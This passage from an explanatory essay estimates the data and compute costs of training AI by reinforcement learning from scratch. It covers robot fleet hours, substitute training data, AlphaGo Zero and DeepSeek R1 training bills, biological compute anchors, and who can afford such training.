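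With these interruptions, the 20 waste-sorting robots in the classrooms each collected less than four hours of data per day, assuming each attempt took about a minute, as the totals imply. In the offices, the robots also had to wait for people to put something in the wrong bin. A drawback of learning on the job is that a robot gets only as much practice as its work provides.

### A billion trials in robot-hours

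The time a fleet needs depends as much on the length of each episode as on the number of episodes. A billion 30-second episodes take 8.3 million robot-hours, which 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day would finish in 417 days. A billion eight-hour episodes take 8 billion robot-hours, and even a million robots on the same schedule would need 400 days.

The table shows the fleet that could finish a billion episodes in 400 days, with each robot running 20 hours a day at an assumed cost of $10 an hour.

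| Length of one episode | Robot-hours | Robots needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds, such as a grasp | 8.3 million | about 1,000 | $83 million |
| 10 minutes, such as assembling a box | 167 million | about 21,000 | $1.7 billion |
| 8 hours, such as a shift in a kitchen | 8 billion | 1 million | $80 billion |

The estimate that trial and error would take millions of robots is therefore reasonable for long tasks but far too high for short ones. Even for long tasks, it depends on the robot learning nothing until the end of the shift. An eight-hour shift contains 960 half-minute actions. If the robot can evaluate each one when it ends, perhaps with a value function like the one in π∗0.6, it could learn many times a day.

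But 20 hours of useful data a day is optimistic. At the rate achieved in the waste-sorting classrooms, 1,000 robots would need about six years rather than 14 months to collect a billion grasps.

The $10 price is also uncertain. It has to cover the robot, its repairs and the people who look after it. If one technician earning $40 an hour supervised ten robots, wages would account for $4 of the $10. Teleoperated demonstrations need one operator per robot, so at the same wage each hour of data would cost more than $40. Unsupervised practice could be much cheaper, but only if the robots can reset the scene and judge their own success.

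None of these fleets came close to a billion trials for a single skill. Grasping took about 600,000, and box assembly took fewer than 2,000 after imitation. But general AI would need a great many skills. If it had to learn 10,000 of them separately, and each took as many robot-hours as waste sorting, the total would be about 95 million robot-hours. A fleet of 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day could collect that in about 16 months. Skills that build on each other would reduce the total, but many skills are harder than sorting waste and would increase it.

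### Can other data replace a robot's own?

Sergey Levine, who worked on the 2016 grasping project and is now at Physical Intelligence, argues against relying on substitutes for robot data, even though robot data is slow to collect and the substitutes are easier to get. These include simulation, videos of people, and recordings made with handheld grippers. In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, he compares them to a spork, which is meant to work as both a spoon and a fork.

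Substitute data is difficult to use because people have to design the connection between it and the robot. A video of someone opening a jar shows five fingers twisting the lid, but a robot with a two-fingered gripper has to open it another way. Only behaviour that works in both settings carries over. Levine thinks this overlap shrinks as models get better, because a more capable model is better at distinguishing a human hand from a gripper, or a simulated cup from a real one, and then learns about each separately. Designers can hide the differences from the model, but this also hides information it needs to do the task well. He concludes that substitute data can supplement real robot data but cannot replace it.

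Some readers of the essay were not convinced. One pointed out that tennis players develop most of their skill in drills and then adjust to real opponents, so the useful question is how much real-world experience a robot needs. Another thought simulators might improve faster than models' ability to tell simulation from reality, and suggested testing Levine's claim by training models on increasing amounts of synthetic data to see whether they get worse. A third argued that human video would be the better source of training data for humanoids, because a human hand is more like a humanoid robot's hand than a simple gripper is.

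The experiments support the view that simulation and video can replace some real robot data, though every system still needed some. The waste-sorting policy reached 67% with simulation alone and 84% once real data was added. V-JEPA 2 learned short tasks from internet video and a small amount of robot data. Human video also seems to become more useful to a model that has trained on a wide enough variety of robots, scenes and tasks, contrary to what Levine's argument would suggest. It is still unclear how much more real robot data harder tasks require, and Levine's company has an interest in the answer because its business is collecting and using that data.

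### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has tried to estimate how much robot data is missing. His *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), starts with the text and images used to train large vision-language models. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view them all, according to a calculation by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. The largest teleoperation dataset reported at the time contained about one year of robot data, which many robots and their operators had collected in less than a year. At that rate, Goldberg writes, a robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

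A model trained only on text can reach a figure of this size. Suppose it trains on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. A person reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need nearly 90,000 years to read them all.

The comparison depends on how fast people read. If everyone read twice as fast, the gap would halve with no change in the text or the robot data. An hour of reading covers about 14,000 words, while an arm that receives 50 commands a second receives 180,000 in an hour. Most of those commands are almost identical to the ones just before them, so the larger number doesn't mean there is more to learn. Nobody knows how many hours of folding laundry would teach as much as an hour of reading.

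A robot might also manage with less data. π∗0.6 was built on a model that had already learned from text and images, so it didn't need robot data to learn what a shirt is. People learn to handle objects in a few years, although evolution has prepared them for it. But Goldberg's figure could also be too low, because text records what people thought worth writing down, while a robot's working day is mostly routine.

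Even if the figure is right, the waiting time is wrong because it assumes that nobody adds more robots. A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours, which is around 100 times the total for a billion grasps but a ninth of the total for a billion eight-hour shifts. A fleet of 100,000 robots working 20 hours a day could collect that much experience in about 15 months.

### Learning on the job

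Goldberg proposes putting robots to work and saving the data. The money they earn pays for their practice, and customers supply real objects that no researcher would think of. To make robots useful enough for someone to buy, he recommends combining machine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, such as calculating the joint angles that will put a hand in the right place or planning a path around obstacles. Engineers can test and repair each part separately, whereas it is hard to find the fault in a single large network that turns images directly into movements.

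He gives Waymo and Ambi Robotics as examples. He co-founded Ambi, which makes package-sorting machines. The machines work without an operator, but they drop a package a few times an hour, and people then help. In four years, the machines collected 22 years of data, or about 193,000 hours, while sorting over 100 million packages. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported totals of more than 250,000 hours and 150 million packages by February 2026.

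Ambi's history also complicates Goldberg's argument. He calls simulation notoriously unreliable for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Yet Satish, Mahler and Goldberg write in *PRIME-1* that training in simulation taught Ambi's robots to grasp a huge variety of items and got the company to market quickly. Simulation was apparently good enough to make the robots useful, and their real work then supplied the data to improve them.

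Ambi Robotics reports that it pretrained its PRIME-1 model on over 20 million images spanning 150,000 hours of operation, about 1% of what its machines had recorded. It used self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from the data itself without labels or rewards, and has not used its data mainly for trial-and-error learning. Working robots can therefore supply data for LeCun's approach as easily as for Silver and Sutton's.

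Roboticists disagree about how long they will need hand-designed methods. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a formal debate in May 2025, at the field's largest conference, on whether data will solve robotics and automation. *Science Robotics* published the debate as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) on the same day as Goldberg's editorial. Supporters of engineering argue that the laws of motion and the geometry of an arm are already known, so a robot wastes experience by learning them from examples. Supporters of data argue that general methods have repeatedly outperformed hand-designed ones as data and computation grew. Goldberg accepts that this will eventually happen in robotics too, and disagrees mainly about when.

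The debate was about methods that learn from large collections of demonstrations, so even the side that favored data was not defending reinforcement learning from scratch. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a commentary on the event, observes that access to data is changing the field whichever side is right.

Levine and Goldberg agree that more working robots are needed. In an interview with the podcast Automated, Levine said that he ultimately wants robots in many different settings, all collecting data. Factories already use more than four million industrial robots, and if each recorded 20 hours a day, they would produce Goldberg's 100,000 years of data in 11 days. This data would be of little use for general AI, because most of these robots repeat the same weld or spray the same panel all day. Goldberg also says that companies save little of the data.

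Varied experience is missing, and the general-purpose robots that could collect it in homes and workshops don't exist yet. Goldberg hopes to develop them by adding related skills, as Ambi's machines went from sorting packages to stacking them. But stacking involves the same packages in the same warehouses, and nobody has yet shown that a series of such steps leads to a robot that can cook.

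## What the training costs and who can pay

The objection to reinforcement learning from scratch ends with premise 5, the claim that only the largest companies and governments can afford to train in simulation or with robot fleets. For a simulated task, most of the cost is for chips, and outsiders can estimate that part by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they run and the hourly rent per chip. Developers rarely publish all three numbers, so outsiders have to infer the missing ones from what is published.

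### The bill for AlphaGo Zero

The best-known estimate of this kind is Dan Huang's *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018). DeepMind had reported that the program played 4.9 million games in its three-day run and spent about 0.4 seconds on each move, but not how many machines played at once. Dan Huang assumed that a game lasts 211 moves on average and that each machine held four TPUs, Google's own AI chips:

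4.9 million games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds ≈ 414 million machine-seconds

414 million ÷ 259,200 seconds in three days ≈ 1,595 machines

1,595 machines × 4 ≈ 6,380 TPUs

6,380 TPUs × 72 hours × $6.50 per hour ≈ $3.0 million

The $6.50 is the hourly price Google charged outside customers for a TPU in March 2018. For the 40-day run of 29 million games, he assumed that a network with twice as many layers takes twice as long per move, and estimated a cost of $35.4 million. His totals come to 61 cents a game for the short run and $1.22 for the long one.

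The number of chips per machine is the weakest assumption. A December 2017 blog post, *AlphaGo Zero: an analysis*, did nearly the same calculation but counted one TPU per machine instead of Dan Huang's four. It arrived at about 2,000 TPUs and reports that Aja Huang of DeepMind's team confirmed the number. At the same rent, 2,000 TPUs would have cost about $940,000 for the three days. With one chip per machine, Dan Huang's figure for the 40-day run falls to about $8.8 million.

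Both estimates cover only the chips that played the games in the final runs. They leave out salaries and any earlier runs that failed. But the rent Google charged presumably included a profit, which DeepMind, as part of the same group, would not have had to pay. Epoch AI priced the final training runs of 124 systems in a similar way in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), and warns that the true costs could be several times larger or smaller.

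Trying different settings can cost far more than one run. *The Cost of Reinforcement Learning* (De Goede, Kampert and Varbanescu, 2022) reports that settings affected how well an AlphaZero-style program played the board game Hive, but that an exhaustive search for the best ones could easily take tens of years of training.

### Why repeating a result is cheaper

At first, AlphaGo Zero looked almost impossible to copy. In *Zero performance*, a post to a mailing list for Go programmers, a programmer calculated that his graphics chip would need 9.3 seconds per move, so playing the 29 million training games would take about 1,700 years.

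Other groups soon got similar results by finding more chips. Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* reports that Facebook trained its program, ELF OpenGo, on 2,000 graphics chips for more than a week, or at least 336,000 chip-hours. Volunteers donated computer time to another program, Leela Zero, which took more than a year to reach the top level. The post introduces KataGo, an open program that also learned from scratch. Robotics researcher Eric Jang credits KataGo with cutting the computation needed for a very strong program by a factor of 40.

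Jang then built a Go program himself in 2026. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, he says the company Prime Intellect donated about $10,000 of computing. He spent about $4,000 on exploratory work and $3,000 on the final run. The final run cost a thousandth of Dan Huang's figure for the three-day run.

Some of the saving comes from faster chips. Jang's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, puts AlphaGo Zero's training at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations). If a modern chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly 40% of the maximum for Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour, a dollar buys 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero's training would cost about $420,000, less than any of the estimates above.

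Better training methods save more. Jang found that a Go program learns faster if it starts on a 9×9 board, which has 81 points instead of the full board's 361. Even random games on a small board end in positions that are easy to score, so the program quickly learns to recognise a won position. It can then apply that knowledge to the full board.

But Jang trained his program to beat KataGo, so unlike DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, it could learn from a strong opponent from the start. His $3,000 doesn't include the cost of producing KataGo. At the time of the interview, he was still checking whether he could train a program from scratch, so the $3,000 isn't yet the cost of repeating AlphaGo Zero's achievement.

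Jang's program, AutoGo, plays on the full 19×19 board, as AlphaGo Zero did, as well as on the small one. It is harder to compare the two programs' strength. Jang claimed in AutoGo's published code and notes that his best model won 77% of its games against a recent version of KataGo. But a program trained against one opponent may have learned that opponent's particular weaknesses, and Jang isn't certain that KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo Zero.

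Jang says being the first to do something always takes much more computation than catching up. The first team doesn't know whether its method will work, so it tries to get a result quickly and worries about efficiency later. Those who follow know that the goal is reachable and can copy the parts that mattered. They can only copy these parts if the first team publishes its method, as DeepMind did. A company that had spent a billion dollars discovering how to build general AI might prefer to keep its method secret.

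### What it costs to train a language model by reward

DeepSeek is one of the few developers that have published the cost of this kind of training. It reported that training R1-Zero took 512 chips 198 hours, or about 101,000 chip-hours. It used another 41,000 chip-hours to train R1, the version it released, and 5,000 to prepare examples. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $294,000.

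The $294,000 doesn't include the pretrained model that R1 started from. DeepSeek put the chip time for that model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Neither figure covers salaries or the price of buying chips. *DeepSeek's True Training Cost* (2025), a blog post, quotes a press report that the company had 50,000 Nvidia chips and had spent $1.6 billion on its computing facilities. Only part of that spending belongs to R1, because the same chips serve many projects for years, but creating R1 still cost far more than $294,000.

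Other published figures for the reward stage are similar. MiniMax, another Chinese company, said in 2025 that it had spent about $535,000 renting chips for this stage of its M1 model. A scaling study by Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which would cost more than $800,000 at $2 an hour. Its longest run would cost $200,000, which a well-funded university group could pay.

The largest developers spend much more. Training by reward used under 4% as much computation as pretraining for R1-Zero, but for a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek said that its budget for all training after pretraining exceeded 10% of the pretraining cost. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI showed a chart in which Grok 4 used about as much computation for training by reward as for pretraining. Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's total at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If half of that was training by reward, that half would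 cost roughly $350 million at the prices assumed above, more than 1,000 times what DeepSeek spent on R1.

No leading American developer has published what it spent on reinforcement learning for a 2026 model, or what share of the computation this stage used, so any figure for these models is a guess.

### The price of something to practise on

DeepSeek could train R1-Zero on existing maths and programming problems, but a developer that wants an agent to do office work has to pay for new tasks. Each task needs a working copy of the software, a starting situation (such as a half-finished set of accounts) and a program that checks the result.

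For a January 2026 report, Epoch AI interviewed people who build and buy such tasks. The prices they mentioned were mostly between $200 and $2,000 per task. At $1,000 each, 10,000 tasks would cost $10 million, about 50 times as much as the chip time for R1-Zero. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments over the following year.

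If an accounting task costs $1,000 to build and an agent attempts it 1,000 times, building it adds only a dollar to the cost of each attempt. But after enough attempts the agent learns the peculiarities of that one set of accounts and not much about accounting, so it needs many different tasks, and building those is expensive. Training on Go required only one board and one set of rules for all 29 million games. General AI would need practice at most of the things people do, so building the environments could cost more than running them.

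Ineffable's plan to train agents in simulations would remove much of the cost of writing tasks, but not the cost of building varied worlds.

### What a billion trials would cost

Premise 3 of the objection is that an agent needs billions of trials, but it doesn't include a price per trial. R1-Zero's 5.3 million trials cost about $202,000 in chip time, or just under 4 cents each. Most of that chip time goes into generating the answers, so longer tasks cost more. Ord guesses that a long software task takes a million tokens. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 10,000 tokens, one attempt at such a task would cost about 100 times as much as one of R1-Zero's trials.

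The table compares these prices with the cost of AlphaGo Zero's games and of the robot-hours priced earlier at an assumed $10 each. It leaves out the cost of building environments and of any pretraining.

| One trial | Price per trial | A billion trials |
|---|---|---|
| A maths or programming answer, as in R1-Zero's training | 4 cents | $38 million |
| A 30-second robot grasp | 8 cents | $83 million |
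| A game of Go, on Dan Huang's estimate for the three-day run | 61 cents | $610 million |
| A software task of a million tokens | about $4 | $3.8 billion |
| An eight-hour robot shift | $80 | $80 billion |

Some simulated practice is cheaper still. The 9,500 years of driving in Gigaflow, the Apple researchers' simulator, took at most 1,920 chip-hours, or about $4,000 at $2 an hour. Collecting the same experience with real vehicles at $10 an hour would cost over $800 million.

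A billion trials can therefore cost less than a house or more than almost any company could spend. To judge who can pay, one also has to know how long each trial lasts and whether a computer can run it. Premise 5 is right for long tasks that need a robot and give no useful feedback until the end, but wrong for short tasks with a fast simulator.

### Between one lifetime and all of evolution

These prices apply to single skills. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train general AI from scratch, but researchers have used biology to suggest a lower and an upper figure.

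In a 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. She assumed the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Over 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP.

Her upper figure covers evolution, the process that produced the brain. She estimated that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment, most of them in tiny creatures such as worms, together performed about 10²⁵ operations per second. Multiplying by the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since nervous systems appeared gives about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

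| | Computation | Price at 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.4 million |
| Grok 4, the largest training run with a widely cited estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $690 million |
| The evolution of nervous systems | 10⁴¹ FLOP | $1.4 × 10²³ |

If training had to repeat evolution, it would cost more than the world economy would produce in a billion years at its present size, so no company or government could afford it.

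The lifetime figure is almost certainly too low for a blank agent, which lacks the preparation that evolution gives a newborn. Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much computation as a lifetime, along with an enormous amount of human text, but the resulting language model cannot clear a table. Matching the brain's computation is no use without a way of learning that uses it as well as the brain does.

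The evolution figure is probably far too high. Evolution makes changes at random, and it selects for survival and reproduction, which for most animals has little to do with intelligence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in a 2012 paper, *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*, that engineers could select for intelligence directly and skip much of the waste, though nobody knows how much. Their estimates of the computation needed to repeat evolution vary by a factor of about ten trillion, depending mainly on how much detail of each neuron a simulation has to include.

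Cotra's two figures also exclude the computation needed to simulate the world in which these brains learned. Training an agent in a simulated kitchen takes computation for the kitchen as well as for the agent's network, and a realistic kitchen might need more than the network does.

The lower and upper figures differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. If an agent needs 1,000 human lifetimes' worth of computation, the training would cost about $1.4 billion, and a start-up has raised nearly that much. If it needs a million lifetimes' worth, the training would cost $1.4 trillion, which might take a coalition of governments. Both numbers lie well inside the range, and we can't tell from biology which is closer to the truth.

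### Who is paying now

Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's company, is the clearest example of investors paying for reinforcement learning from scratch. It raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, including the new money, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from its law firm, Cooley. The investors therefore got roughly 22% of a company that had yet to release a product. The venture capital firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round. Quartz (2026) also lists Google, Nvidia and several others as investors, and cites a report that Nvidia's investment arm put in at least $250 million. In September, Kahn gave the valuation as $5 billion, almost unchanged.

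Muvija M reported for Reuters that the state-owned British Business Bank invested $20 million, or £15 million according to BusinessCloud. That is less than 2% of the round. The government's Sovereign AI fund also invested. These investments make the British state a minor shareholder in a private company's experiment, which is very different from a government paying for the training itself.

Google and Nvidia, two of the investors, are also suppliers to Ineffable. Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that Ineffable had chosen it as its "preferred cloud partner" and would use one of the largest groups of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips on Google's service. Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* calls Google the exclusive partner, which would leave Ineffable less room to bargain over prices. Either way, some of Google's and Nvidia's investment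 will probably return to them as payment for computing.

If Ineffable spent all $1.1 billion on chips at the prices assumed above, it could buy about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 1.6 times Grok 4's total, or about 800 human lifetimes' worth. It would have nothing left for salaries, building simulations or a second attempt. Newer chips should provide more computation per dollar, but the company could afford few failures on this scale without raising more money.

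The largest companies can afford the training. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent more than $90 billion on data centres and other capital equipment in 2025, or about as much every four days as Ineffable has raised in total. Much of that equipment serves customers rather than research. A closer comparison is OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024, which Epoch AI put at about $5 billion. Even DeepSeek, which has a reputation for training models cheaply, has reportedly spent more on its facilities than Ineffable has raised.

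### Discovery, repetition and robots

If finding out how to build general AI through reinforcement learning takes many large training runs, only a company with billions of dollars can afford it. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments, not for the final training of the models it released. The cost of the final run also grew about threefold every year between 2009 and 2022 in the 124 systems that Epoch AI studied.

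However, the discovery might not need large runs. It may require a better way of learning, such as one that retains old skills while adding new ones, and a small team could test that on a few robots playing Atari. Keen Technologies is trying something like this. Ineffable's case also shows that a new company with a famous founder can use the resources of large ones. Smaller organizations can therefore attempt the training, though most that do so at scale will need money or chips from the largest companies or governments.

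Repeating the discovery would probably cost far less. In Go, the cost of a strong program fell from millions of dollars to thousands within nine years, helped by open programs that others had paid to train. If the developer released its finished network, others could start from that and skip most of the training. If it kept both the network and the method secret, others would have to repeat much of the search, though they would know that it could succeed.

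The price of robots, repairs and human helpers doesn't fall as quickly as the price of computation. Many laboratories could afford the few robots that Physical Intelligence used to practise folding laundry, but not a million robots working eight-hour shifts. Recordings of the robots' experience cost almost nothing to copy, so one company could pay for the fleet and thousands of others could use the recordings. But a company that had spent billions on its robots would have good reason to keep the recordings to itself.
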